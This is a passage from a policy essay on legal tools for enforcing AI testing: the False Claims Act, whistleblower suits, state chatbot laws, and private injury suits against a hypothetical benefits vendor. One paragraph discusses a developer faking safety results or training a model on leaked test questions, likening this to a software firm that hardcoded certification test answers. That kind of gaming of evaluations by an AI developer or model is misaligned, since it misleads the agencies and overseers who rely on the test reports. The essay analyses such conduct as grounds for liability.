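The best data on these suits come from *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud* (Leder-Luis 2023), which uses Justice Department records on 5,967 whistleblower suits filed up to 2012. Only 32 percent of the suits recovered anything. The government joined 27.5 percent, and 92 percent of those succeeded. These figures imply that only about 9 percent of the rest did. Part of the gap exists because the department is good at picking strong cases, but a whistleblower the government turns down will still probably lose. Half of the suits took more than two and a half years, and the median reward in a successful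 one was about $229,000.

An engineer at the benefits vendor would face a similar calculation. If the case is worth $2 million, the engineer's share is 20 percent and the chance of success is 32 percent, the expected reward is about $130,000 before the lawyer's cut. That is not much for someone who may never work in the industry again. Because the reward grows with the size of the fraud, whistleblowers have much more incentive to expose a large contractor than a small one, no matter how dangerous the small one's product is.

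Whistleblowers nonetheless start most of the important cases. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports the highest yearly total in the Act's history, with more than $5.3 billion of it from whistleblower suits. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 new suits that year, breaking the record of 980 set the year before. The $6.8 billion includes judgments as well as settlements, so it probably counts the award against Janssen, which the company is appealing and may never have to pay in full.

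About $5.7 billion of the total came from health care cases. Cases involving the Defense Department brought in more than $600 million, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). So most of the investigators, lawyers and precedents come from health care, and an AI case would have to draw on them.

#### The constitutional challenge

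Defendants argue that a private person who sues for the United States takes a power to enforce federal law that belongs only to the president and the executive branch. In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida became the first in decades to accept a version of this argument. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, had accused her employer and related companies of giving Medicare false diagnosis codes. The judge dismissed her suit, ruling that a whistleblower is an "officer of the United States", whom the president or another authorized official must appoint.

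The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on September 1, 2026, in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*. Judge Elizabeth Branch reasoned that an officer must hold a continuing position, while a whistleblower's role lasts for one case, brings at most a single payment and passes to nobody else. The court compared the role with that of a surgeon whom the 19th-century pension office paid for each examination. The Supreme Court had held that the surgeon was not an officer. The Justice Department had stayed out of Zafirov's fraud case but joined the case to defend the law.

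The ruling covers only the Appointments Clause. The Eleventh Circuit sent back to the trial judge the arguments that the president has too little control over whistleblowers and that the Constitution gives the power to sue for the United States to the president alone. Janssen raised a constitutional challenge in the Third Circuit, which heard the case in March 2026 and then appointed a mediator. Morrison Foerster reported in October that the case was still pending, that two Fifth Circuit judges had asked for the question to be reconsidered, and that three Supreme Court justices had shown interest in it in 2023. The firm expects the Supreme Court to decide it.

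If whistleblower suits were no longer allowed, the Justice Department could still sue on its own, and it opened 401 investigations in fiscal 2025. But it would lose the source of more than three-quarters of that year's total. An agency that relies on the Act to enforce AI testing should therefore have another way to learn about skipped tests.

### Whether the lawsuits change behavior

Large recoveries don't prove that the Act prevents fraud, since they could equally mean that fraud is widespread. Leder-Luis tried to measure prevention directly by sorting Medicare whistleblower cases into groups with similar allegations and studying the four largest groups he could trace in billing data.

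For each group, he estimated what Medicare would have spent if nobody had sued. He did this with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other kinds of spending, or of spending at other hospitals, that had followed the same path before the first lawsuit. Because few kinds of spending rise as fast as a successful fraud, he also allowed the comparison series to come from earlier or later years. The estimated saving is the gap between real and synthetic spending after the first suit. He counted savings for only five years and discounted the later ones by 10 percent a year.

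| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Estimated saving over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals inflated "outlier" payments, the extra sums Medicare pays for very costly patients | $923 million | $17.5 billion |
| The maker of Botox promoted it for unapproved uses | $600 million | None; spending rose by $42 million more than expected |
| Hospitals kept patients overnight for a spinal procedure they could have had as outpatients | $214 million | $281 million |
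| Hospitals admitted patients who didn't need admission | $172 million | $1.2 billion |
| Total | $1.9 billion | $18.9 billion |

The savings are about ten times the settlements, and the government spent at most $108.5 million in 2018 on handling all health care whistleblower suits. The Botox result is explained by the Food and Drug Administration's decision, two months after the settlement, to approve the drug for migraine, which is close to the headache use the company had been promoting.

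The total depends almost entirely on the outlier payments, and Medicare changed its rules for those soon after the lawsuits began. The first suit dates from November 2002. In June 2003, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, announced a new payment formula that closed the loophole, which it said had cost more than $2 billion in 2002 (CMS 2003). The hospital chain Tenet, the main defendant, cut its outlier billing by $700 million a year in anticipation of new rules, according to California Healthline's *Tenet To Voluntarily Reduce Medicare Outlier Payments by $700 Million Per Year*. The lawsuits may have hastened the reform, but the new formula alone would probably have produced most of the fall in spending.

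The estimate also assumes that outlier payments would otherwise have kept climbing. Assuming instead that spending would have stayed level in all four groups, Leder-Luis calculates a total saving of $5.6 billion, still nearly three times the settlements. Without the outlier cases, the other three groups saved about $1.5 billion against $987 million in settlements, a respectable return but far below ten to one.

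The figures may be too high because the four groups contain some of the largest successful suits, about 7 percent of all health care settlement money, and smaller suits may deter less. They may also be too low because Leder-Luis could not measure other kinds of fraud that firms never attempted for fear of a suit.

The evidence on hospital admissions is stronger. *Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement* (Howard and Leder-Luis, 2026) used all Medicare claims from 2005 to 2019 to compare hospitals that were sued at different times. After a suit, the share of emergency patients that hospitals admitted fell by 3.6 percentage points, and deaths did not increase. The estimated saving was $1.3 billion over five years, which is more believable because it is close to the earlier estimate for the same kind of case.

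Leder-Luis also helped write the ambulance study, in which civil suits had no detectable effect. The two findings are compatible because the defendants differed. A hospital chain can pay, wants to stay in business and will need Medicare's business next year, while many ambulance companies closed. The benefits vendor has a limited ability to pay, like the ambulance companies, but it needs the government's continued business, as the hospitals do.

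### Cybersecurity promises

Contractors' promises about computer security resemble AI testing duties more closely than medical bills do. In both cases, a firm promises to follow a technical procedure, the government can't see whether it does, and a lapse may never cause visible harm. In October 2021, the Justice Department started a Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative to bring False Claims Act cases over such promises. The table lists some of the resulting cases and describes the government's allegations, which most of the firms settled without admitting liability.

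| Firm | Settlement | Allegation | Did data leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Health Services, 2022 | $930,000 | Kept medical records from US posts in Iraq and Afghanistan outside the secure system | No outside breach alleged |
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | $9 million | Misstated its compliance with defense and NASA security rules | Not the basis of the settlement |
| Jelly Bean Communications Design, 2023 | $293,771 | Failed to maintain a children's health insurance website | Yes, from about 500,000 applications |
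| Verizon, 2023 | $4.1 million | Sold agencies an internet service that missed some required controls | No breach alleged |
| Guidehouse and Nan McKay, 2024 | $11.3 million | Skipped security tests before launching a rent relief website | Yes, within 12 hours |
| Penn State University, 2024 | $1.25 million | Misstated its progress on security requirements | No breach alleged |
| MORSECORP, 2025 | $4.6 million | Left a self-assessed score of 104 on file after a consultant found it was minus 142 | No breach alleged |
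| Illumina, 2025 | $9.8 million | Sold gene sequencers with weak software security | The government called this irrelevant |
| Georgia Tech's research arm, 2025 | $875,000 | Ran a lab without antivirus software and filed a misleading score | No breach alleged |

Most of these cases did not depend on a security breach, because the firm made a false claim when it billed for security it had not provided. This is an advantage over ordinary liability, under which nobody can sue until something goes wrong.

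The Guidehouse case closely resembles the hypothetical benefits example. Guidehouse and Nan McKay ran New York's system for distributing federal rent relief during the pandemic. Their contracts required security tests before launch, which neither firm completed. The site went live on June 1, 2021, and the state shut it down about 12 hours later because some applicants' personal information had appeared on the internet. Guidehouse paid $7.6 million and Nan McKay paid $3.7 million. A company owned by a former Guidehouse employee had brought the suit and received almost $2 million.

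It is harder to establish what firms changed afterwards. Most of the settlements required firms to pay but not to add security measures. MORSECORP corrected its score nearly a year after its consultant's finding and three months after the government subpoenaed the company. Verizon reported and fixed its own failures before it settled, which earned it credit.

The Georgia Tech case is the clearest example of the Act changing behavior inside an organization. According to the government's complaint, the professor who ran the lab had refused for years to install antivirus software. In late 2021, administrators realized that they might be billing the government falsely, so they suspended invoices for the lab's contracts. The professor relented within days, before anyone had sued and faster than a lawsuit could have forced the change.

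One lab's case is only an anecdote, though, and nobody has published a study of cybersecurity like those on Medicare. The settlements are also small for the larger firms. The rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne had sales of about $2 billion a year, so its $9 million settlement was less than half of 1 percent of one year's sales. Such a firm has more reason to worry about its standing with defense officials than about the settlement. Any of the larger amounts in the table would put a company the size of the benefits vendor out of business.

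### IBM and the reach of a certification

The Justice Department has also applied the Act to promises that have little to do with the product. In May 2025 it started a Civil Rights Fraud Initiative against recipients of federal money that discriminate unlawfully, with a particular focus on diversity programs. In April 2026 IBM agreed to pay about $17 million in the initiative's first major settlement, but denied liability.

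The January 2025 order in which President Trump ended affirmative action for contractors also told agencies to make contractors and grantees certify that they run no unlawful diversity programs, and agree that their compliance is material to payment. The IBM settlement leaves open whether such a certification would hold up in court. A defendant could point out that the government had known about corporate diversity programs for decades and kept paying.

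IBM's payment was larger than any in the cybersecurity table, even though no court ever ruled on the legal theory behind it. This shows how much pressure a certification can put on a company. A president could order a similar certification for AI testing without waiting for Congress. A vague certification would invite cases that depend on officials' politics, because officials could accuse any firm of violating it.

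### False claims about AI systems

No publicly known False Claims Act judgment or settlement is based on a false statement about the safety of an AI system. That doesn't show that nobody has made such a statement or been sued over one, because agencies began buying generative AI in quantity only in 2025, suits start under seal, and half of them last more than two and a half years.

The nearest precedent concerns ordinary medical software. The government paid doctors to adopt electronic health records, provided that the software had passed a certification test. According to the Justice Department, the company eClinicalWorks cheated on part of the test. Its software was supposed to look up any drug in a standard list of codes, but the company instead wrote the 16 codes that the test required directly into the program. Doctors who bought the software then claimed federal payments for using certified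 records, unaware that the company had cheated to get the certification.

In 2017, eClinicalWorks paid $155 million to settle allegations that it had cheated on the certification of its health records software. About $30 million went to the whistleblower, a technician who had worked with the software at a New York City jail. Doctors who used the software, not the company, had claimed the federal payments, but the Act also covers those who cause others to submit false claims. A model developer that faked its safety results could also be liable if contractors relied on them when they billed an agency. Training a model on leaked test questions would be similar to what eClinicalWorks was accused of, which was writing the 16 drug codes needed for the certification test directly into its software.

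This settlement also required eClinicalWorks to accept outside oversight of its software quality for five years, give customers the corrected version free, and let them move their records to a competitor without charge. The health department could demand this because it can exclude a firm from Medicare and Medicaid business. An agency settling an AI case could similarly use the threat of debarment to ask for independent testing.

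The Act gives the government little direct leverage over developers that sell to agencies for almost nothing. Triple damages on a $1 price would be $3, leaving only the per-claim penalties. But if a developer lied about testing to obtain the full $200 million from a defense contract and the model proved worthless, the damages could reach $600 million.

### What the benefits vendor would owe

Suppose the vendor skips its tests for a year and sends 12 invoices, each listing an accepted report that doesn't exist. A court could measure the government's loss in at least two ways.

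| | Loss is the skipped tests | Loss is the whole contract |
|---|---|---|
| Government's loss | $600,000 | $12 million |
| Three times the loss | $1.8 million | $36 million |
| Twelve penalties | $171,696 to $343,428 | $171,696 to $343,428 |
| Total owed | $1.97 million to $2.14 million | $36.2 million to $36.3 million |
| Most the vendor could pay | All of it | $3 million |
| Break-even probability | 28 to 30 percent | 20 percent |
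| Whistleblower's share if the government joins | About $300,000 to $540,000 | $450,000 to $750,000 of the $3 million |

A court would more likely accept the smaller figure. The usual measure of loss is the difference between what the government paid for and what it got, and the agency got a year of screening decisions, most of them presumably correct. In the SAIC case, the D.C. Circuit held that the government can recover everything it paid only if it proves that what it received had no value. A contract that lists testing separately at $50,000 a month makes the smaller figure very hard to dispute. That helps the government prove some loss, but it also helps the vendor argue that the loss was no larger.

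Courts have awarded the full price where the government got no usable or measurable benefit. In 2012, the Second Circuit upheld an award based on an entire federal training grant because the fellows had not received the training that the Cornell University program had described. To use this argument, the agency would need to show that an untested version was so unreliable that its decisions were worthless. The agency might succeed if caseworkers had to redo every application.

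A middle option is to measure damages by the cost of rechecking all 40,000 decisions, which at $30 each would be $1.2 million. Tripled, that is $3.6 million before penalties, more than the vendor has. The agency would have a good argument for this sum if it had actually done the rechecking and kept the bills.

The smaller award would deter the vendor only if it expected at least a 28 percent chance of being caught and losing. Fewer than a third of whistleblower suits recover anything, and many frauds never lead to a suit, so the Act alone probably wouldn't make this vendor run its tests. But a fraud judgment is also a ground for debarment, which would cost the vendor $3.6 million in lost profit over three years. The award and the lost profit would total at least $5.6 million, though the vendor would probably close before losing that much.

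### Paperwork and danger

Critics object, with good reason, that the Act punishes false paperwork rather than danger. A vendor that runs every required test, honestly reports very poor results and still gets paid owes nothing under the Act, while one that invents a report for a system that works perfectly may owe millions. Damages depend on the contract price, not on how many people the system could hurt. Firms may also respond by promising less, or by hiring lawyers to review their certificates instead of the engineers they need to review their models.

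Dangers often stay hidden because of false paperwork. Triple Canopy's scorecards concealed guards who couldn't shoot, and the missing tests at Guidehouse would probably have found the leak before applicants' data reached the internet. An agency depends on such records even more when it buys an AI system than when it hires guards, because it can't judge the system by looking at it. Punishing false claims makes the records more trustworthy, and the government can do so before anyone is hurt. The materiality test makes cases harder for prosecutors, but it also removes cases about trivial forms.

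The Act's effect on safety therefore depends on what the agency asked the vendor to promise. Penalizing a vendor for lying about filing a model card protects hardly anyone, but a vendor that lies about passing a hidden test on 2,000 past applications conceals what the agency needs to know. An agency with a second supplier can refuse a vendor that wants to promise less.

A harder problem is that the people harmed get none of the money. If the untested update wrongly refused 1,000 people who lost $2,000 each, their $2 million loss would not enter the calculation, and everything the vendor paid would go to the Treasury and the whistleblower.

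## Letting injured people sue

The 1,000 people whom the untested update wrongly refused would need their own legal claim to recover their $2,000 each, and the vendor's contract probably doesn't give them one. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), public health clinics sued drug makers for charging more than the companies' agreements with the federal government allowed. The Supreme Court rejected the suit because Congress had left enforcement to federal officials. Applicants who sued because the vendor skipped a test it had promised an agency would face a similar objection. They could allege negligence instead, but many states don't allow negligence suits over purely financial losses.

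A legislature can remove the obstacle by writing a private right of action into the law. Few early AI laws had one. In 2024, Stortz, Callen and Love noted in *Litigation Minute* that Utah and Colorado had left enforcement to officials, while Tennessee let people sue over AI imitations of their voice or likeness. Since then, California, Washington and Oregon have allowed private suits under their chatbot laws.

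### Who may sue, and for which breach

The narrowest right to sue covers only people harmed by the breach. A Michigan chatbot bill, pending in January 2026, would let minors and their guardians sue only over actual harm, but the attorney general could seek a penalty even if no one was harmed (Law360, *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk*, 2026). A New York bill on personalized pricing would let consumers, employees and labor organizations sue. Unions and advocacy groups already have lawyers and don't need a large loss to make a case worthwhile. Letting them sue therefore brings more suits, and more of those suits aim to stop a practice than to win compensation.

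The legislature also has to choose which breaches people can sue over. A right to sue over any breach would let an applicant sue because the vendor filed a test report two days late. Requiring an injury would prevent that suit, but it would leave nobody to enforce duties whose breach hurts no particular person. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires companies that offer AI companions to publish a yearly count of how often they referred users to a crisis service. Only an injured person can sue, and the law gives the attorney general no role, as the law firm Miller Nash points out in *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*. A missing report injures no one, so a company that never published one would probably face no consequence under the law.

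The Constitution lets federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury, and no state legislature can remove that limit. *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation* (Goldberg and Hansen, 2025), a Progressive Policy Institute paper that opposes private suits over AI rules, relies on two Supreme Court cases. *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) concerned a website that had published wrong information about a man. The Court ruled that a purely procedural violation isn't enough. It sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, which decided that the errors had harmed Robins and let him continue, though Goldberg and Hansen present the ruling as an order to dismiss. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Only the 1,853 whose reports it had sent to businesses could sue over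 the false match.

On that reasoning, the 1,000 wrongly refused applicants could sue in federal court, but the other 39,000, whose applications the untested system decided correctly, could not. State courts don't have to follow the federal rule. If a state law lets uninjured people sue and the company moves their case to federal court, that court will usually send it back. Whether uninjured people can sue therefore depends on how the state law is worded.

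### Whether a lawyer will take the case

Suppose it takes $100,000 of lawyers' and experts' time to prove that the untested update caused a wrong refusal, and that such a case succeeds one time in four. Americans usually pay their own lawyers, win or lose. A lawyer who works for a third of the recovery could expect $167 from one applicant's $2,000 claim. If the statute makes a losing vendor pay the applicant's lawyer, the expected fee rises to about $25,000, which is still far less than the case costs. A class action that joins all 1,000 claims would recover $2 million if it won, so the lawyer's expected fee would be about $167,000, enough to make the case worth taking.

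The fee rule still matters for larger individual claims. In California an injured user who wins can recover reasonable attorney's fees, and in Oregon the court may award them to a winning plaintiff. Neither law makes a losing user pay the company's legal fees. A law that did would deter nearly everyone with a modest claim, since the company's legal bill could be many times the damages.

Class actions work much better for missing disclosures than for injuries. If a chatbot never told anyone that it was artificial, every user has the same complaint. Injuries depend on each person's history, so courts seldom let a class sue over them. A law that creates many disclosure duties and lets people sue over all of them will therefore bring large suits about missing notices and individual suits about serious harm. A state may not be able to forbid class actions in federal court. In *Shady Grove v. Allstate*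 (2010), the Supreme Court let one proceed there even though New York barred class actions for the kind of penalty at issue.

Companies can avoid many suits by having users agree to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides each claim separately. A North Carolina bill on rent-setting software would cancel forced arbitration agreements, but the Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that federal law overrides state rules that interfere with such agreements. The clauses work best against adult users, because minors can often cancel their contracts and the benefits applicants never signed anything with the vendor.

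Some legislatures make the plaintiff give notice first. A Vermont privacy bill would require consumers to notify the attorney general and send the company a demand letter before suing, which screens out careless claims without much burden on serious ones. The bill also exempts companies with less than $25 million in revenue from private suits. A similar exemption in an AI testing law would cover the benefits vendor unless it had other large customers. It would generally protect the firms least able to repair the harm they do.

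A right to cure goes further, because it lets the company escape the suit by fixing the breach. Goldberg and Hansen cite California's attorney general, who reported in 2021 that 75 percent of companies came into compliance after receiving a notice to cure a privacy violation. Most of the rest were still within their deadline or under investigation, so the final share may have been higher. This is good evidence that firms fix what an official points out, but not that they comply before a notice arrives. The benefits vendor could wait to test until somebody complained. Testing the next version wouldn't help an applicant who had already missed three months of rent. A law could let firms cure a missing document but deny the option once a breach has hurt someone.

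### Defenses

Ordinary negligence law doesn't excuse a firm just because it did what others in its industry do. In a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable for not fitting radios that would have received the weather warning, even though few tugs had them. Firms would prefer a statute that protects anyone who follows a named standard. Goldberg and Hansen want compliance with the law to be a complete defense.

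Whether compliance with a safety standard should be a complete defense depends on who checks. Since *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), patients have mostly been unable to sue under state law over the design of a medical device that has passed the Food and Drug Administration's most thorough review. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each such application. An AI developer that follows a framework it wrote itself has had no comparable review. A complete defense would also block most suits over harms that the standard's drafters hadn't foreseen, and such harms are common when a technology is new. A milder rule would let a jury count compliance in the firm's favor without making it decisive.

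Laws in California and Utah now bar defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, Alston & Bird reports. Plaintiffs still have to prove fault or a defect, so these laws don't make a developer liable for everything its system does.

Suppliers to the federal government have a defense that private sellers lack. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect under state law if three things are true:

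- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Courts disagree on whether the government contractor defense covers civilian goods. The Third Circuit applied it to an ambulance, while the Ninth Circuit has limited it to military equipment.

Even if the defense covered the benefits system, the redrafted contract would help the vendor only a little. The agency sets the tests and accepts the reports but doesn't design the software, so the vendor would remain responsible for faults in its own design. That would change if the agency had dictated the threshold at which the system refuses people. The third condition helps safety because a vendor that knows of a flaw keeps the defense only if it tells the agency. The defense will matter most for military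 AI, where officials may write detailed specifications and the people harmed may then have no one to sue.

### The chatbot laws compared

Twelve states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The table shows who can enforce some of these laws and, for comparison, the Texas AI act, which isn't a chatbot law but covers AI built to encourage self-harm.

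| Law | In force from | Who may sue | Injury required | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Injured person | Any "injury in fact" | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 | Injured person | Loss of money or property, or other injury in fact | Same as California |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | Injured person or attorney general | Economic loss for private suits, none for the attorney general | For private suits, actual damages, which a judge may increase up to threefold within a $25,000 cap |
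| New Hampshire HB 143 | January 1, 2026 | Attorney general | Harm to a child, for damages | At least $1,000 per violation, owed to the child or parent |
| New York Article 47 | November 5, 2025 | Attorney general | None | Up to $15,000 a day |
| New York's 2026 law on minors | January 1, 2027 | Attorney general | None | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Texas AI act | January 1, 2026 | Attorney general, after 60 days to cure | None, but the firm must have intended the harm | Up to $200,000 for an incurable violation |

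California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. For users they know to be minors, they must also give regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human and take steps against sexual content. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, points out that the duties toward minors depend on the company's actual knowledge. A company that never asks a user's age can answer a suit by saying it didn't know the user was a minor. Oregon's law also covers companies with "reason to believe" that a user is a minor, so a plaintiff could point to messages about homework or school. Washington's law covers both known minors and chatbots directed at minors, but doesn't define "directed".

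New Hampshire's law contradicts itself. According to its title, New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 143* (2025) creates a private right of action, and the text makes companies liable to the child or parent for at least $1,000 per violation. But another paragraph gives the attorney general the "sole right of action", and only after the company has had 90 days to satisfy the attorney general that it has fixed the problem. A family apparently can't sue, and would have to rely on the state to collect damages for it. The law covers only services whose sole purpose is open-ended AI conversation. A company violates it only if it knew that a message was meant to push a child toward self-harm, drugs, violence or sexual conduct, so careless testing would not be a violation.

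The Washington law has a less visible gap. Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) opens with findings about emotional dependency and self-harm among minors, but it is enforced through the state's general Consumer Protection Act, which lets a person sue only over an injury to "business or property". In April 2026, nine days after the governor signed the chatbot bill, the state's Supreme Court ruled in *Montes v. SPARC Group LLC* (Gordon McCloud, 2026) that a shopper who had paid $6 for leggings falsely advertised as marked down from $12.50 had no claim, because the leggings were worth what she paid. The court also repeated that personal injury and mental distress don't count as injuries under the act.

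A family whose child was harmed could therefore recover little under the chatbot law. The family might get back the price of a subscription if the company had sold the product as safer than it was. Alston & Bird describes the law as allowing consumers to recover damages for "any harm", which seems broader than what Washington's law allows. The attorney general, who doesn't have to prove injury, will have to bring the cases over the harms described in the legislature's findings, and families will have to sue under ordinary injury law.

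Oregon has the opposite problem, because the number of private suits could be very large. The statute doesn't define a violation, and JD Supra's *Oregon SB 1546* warns that if each message counted separately, one user's claim could reach tens of thousands of dollars.

New York has twice relied on its attorney general to enforce chatbot laws. The first, a law on AI companions, took effect in November 2025, and its fines go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The second, signed on October 28, 2026, bans a dozen kinds of chatbot behavior toward minors, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging secrecy. Its complaint portal gives officials some of the information that private plaintiffs would otherwise bring to court. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Gluck's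 concern that some of the categories are vague. Vague duties pose less legal risk to companies when only one public office can enforce them than when any lawyer can.

Nobody can sue under the Oregon or Washington law before January 2027. The best-known cases against chatbot companies began before any of the laws in the table took effect and rely on ordinary injury law.

### What developers changed after the injury suits

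In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, along with its founders and Google, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the case go ahead. She allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product and claim that its design was defective, and declined at that stage to rule that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties settled in January 2026, after the case had reached discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

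Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son. OpenAI denied liability that November.

| Date | Lawsuits | Product changes | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues (October 22) | Character.AI announces new protections for minors the same day | National press coverage |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character Technologies (December 9) | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls (December 12) | Texas attorney general opens an investigation (December 12) |
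| March 2025 | Garcia's case continues | Character.AI starts sending parents activity reports | More state chatbot bills |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue (August 26) | OpenAI describes planned safeguards the same day | National press coverage |
| September 2025 | Both cases continue | OpenAI promises parental controls (September 2) and launches them (September 29) | Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies (September 11); Senate hearing (September 16) |
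| October and November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI (November 6) | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for users under 18 (October 29), effective by November 25 | California enacts SB 243 (October 13); senators propose a national ban on AI companions for minors (October 28) |
| January 2026 | Garcia settles | OpenAI begins to estimate users' ages on ChatGPT (January 20) | SB 243 takes effect |

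The timing strongly suggests that the suits had some influence. Both companies responded publicly on the day they were sued, and within a week OpenAI had promised parental controls. But a company can't design such controls in a week, so some of the work must already have been under way. The suits probably affected when the companies announced and released these features more than whether they built them.

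Character.AI's most costly change, closing open-ended chat to minors, is the hardest to attribute to any one cause. It came a year after Garcia sued and five months after the judge's ruling, but only 16 days after California's governor signed SB 243 and one day after senators proposed a national ban. The company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. Meta, which neither family had sued, announced parental controls for its AI characters in the same month. That suggests a wider cause than the two lawsuits, although Meta was facing many other suits over young users of its social networks.

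The lawsuits, the press and the legislators also influenced each other. Much of the press coverage was about the suits, and parents who had sued testified at the Senate hearing in September 2025. The sequence of events suggests that injury suits helped bring about changes the companies had been slow to make. It can't show what the suits would have achieved alone, or whether the new features made any young user safer.

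### Evidence from medicine

Doctors have faced injury suits for much longer, and researchers have compared places where the threat of a suit is stronger and weaker. Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 such studies in *JAMA* in 2020. Most found no link between the risk of a malpractice suit and the quality of care. Of the 20 studies that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association and 5 found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of hospital readmissions and avoidable admissions found an association.

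These findings are discouraging, but medical malpractice is an imperfect comparison. The studies mostly measured the effect of somewhat more or less liability, such as a state's cap on damages, and could not compare liability with no liability. Doctors also carry insurance, and their premiums usually depend more on their specialty and location than on their own record, so a careful doctor saves little. Few injured patients sue, and in a study of New York hospitals in 1984, fewer than 2 percent of those injured by negligent care filed a claim. An AI company that pays its own judgments has more to lose than an insured doctor, but a person wrongly refused benefits is, if anything, less likely to sue than an injured patient.

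Lawsuits can also do harm by driving suppliers away. In the 1980s a small Texas company, Vitek, sold jaw implants coated with Teflon. Many failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of Teflon per implant. DuPont won nearly every case but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defense. Silicone breast implants led to similar suits against suppliers, and by the early 1990s several large chemical companies had stopped selling to makers of permanent implants.

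A 2022 paper by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of medical implants afterward fell by roughly a third compared with other medical devices, while the suppliers' patenting of new polymers didn't change significantly. Implant makers lost their materials because the suppliers gave up what was, for them, a tiny market. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from liability if they had only delivered a material to specification.

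A frontier developer is in a similar position when it sells model access for a few thousand dollars a year to a start-up that builds a medical or legal product. If courts made the developer pay for everything the start-up did wrong, the developer could refuse such customers. That would sometimes be good, for example if the customer planned a companion for young children without safeguards. But a developer can't easily tell careful start-ups from careless ones, and might drop them all. A statute can reduce this danger by making each firm responsible for the part it controls, as Colorado's new law does.

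Liability can also encourage new products. In an earlier paper, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in states that limited malpractice damages, presumably because doctors who feared suits had been buying safer equipment. By the same logic, hospitals and agencies that can be sued over an AI system have a reason to pay for testing tools. The effect on innovation seems to depend on whether a firm can reduce its risk by buying or building something safer or, like DuPont, only by leaving the market.

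### The case against private suits

Goldberg and Hansen mainly argue that lawyers who profit from enforcement choose different cases than a public official would. An attorney general can look into an error, decide that the firm acted in good faith and settle for a repair. A private lawyer looks for violations that are easy to prove and repeated across thousands of people, whether or not anyone was hurt. One woman filed more than 600 suits against hotels whose websites lacked accessibility information, though she didn't intend to stay at them. Lawyers sued Subway because some of its footlong sandwiches measured 11½ inches. Suits under Illinois's biometric privacy law rose from 9 to 134 a year after the state's Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs needed no injury.

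Such suits produce settlements because defending them costs so much. If the benefits vendor would pay $200,000 to defend a case that it would probably win, settling for $150,000 would be sensible, even if it had run every test. The threat of suits encourages testing only if vendors that test are sued less often than vendors that don't. If the duties are vague, or plaintiffs can sue without being injured, careful and careless vendors pay about the same.

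Most of this criticism applies to suits by uninjured people. Goldberg and Hansen accept that injured people should be able to sue and think existing law already lets them. In 2004, California voters addressed the worst of the problem by requiring private plaintiffs under the state's unfair competition law to have lost money or property. SB 243 and Oregon's law also require an injury. These requirements won't stop every weak case, because lawyers can find new ways to claim an injury.

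The claim that existing law is enough is less convincing. Existing law worked tolerably well for the families in the chatbot cases, because injury law has always covered deaths. It also lets people sue over harms no legislature foresaw. For example, Alston & Bird describes a suit in which a mass shooting victim's family alleges that the shooter used a chatbot to plan the attack. But the benefits applicants may have no claim under existing law, because their loss was financial and they had no contract.

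Goldberg and Hansen also expect government enforcement to be faster, but it was slower with chatbots. In October 2026, two years after Garcia sued Character Technologies, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hurt children and deceived adults. Officials also have limited time, as Colorado's tiny enforcement budget shows.

For the benefits program, a legislature could answer most of the objections by tying the right to sue to the test reports. An applicant could sue only if a version without an accepted report had wrongly refused or delayed them. The court would presume that the missing test caused the error unless the vendor proved otherwise. A vendor that ran its tests would be safe from these suits, and the decision records would settle most cases before anyone hired an expert.

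If each claim has a one in four chance of success, the 1,000 claims cost the vendor an expected $500,000, which is less than the $600,000 it saves by skipping the tests. If the presumption raised the chance to three in four, the expected cost would be $1.5 million. The vendor has enough assets to pay the full $2 million it would owe if every claim succeeded. Each refusal letter would have to state which version made the decision and whether that version had passed the tests, because an applicant who never learns this has no reason to call a lawyer.

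## Fixing damages by statute

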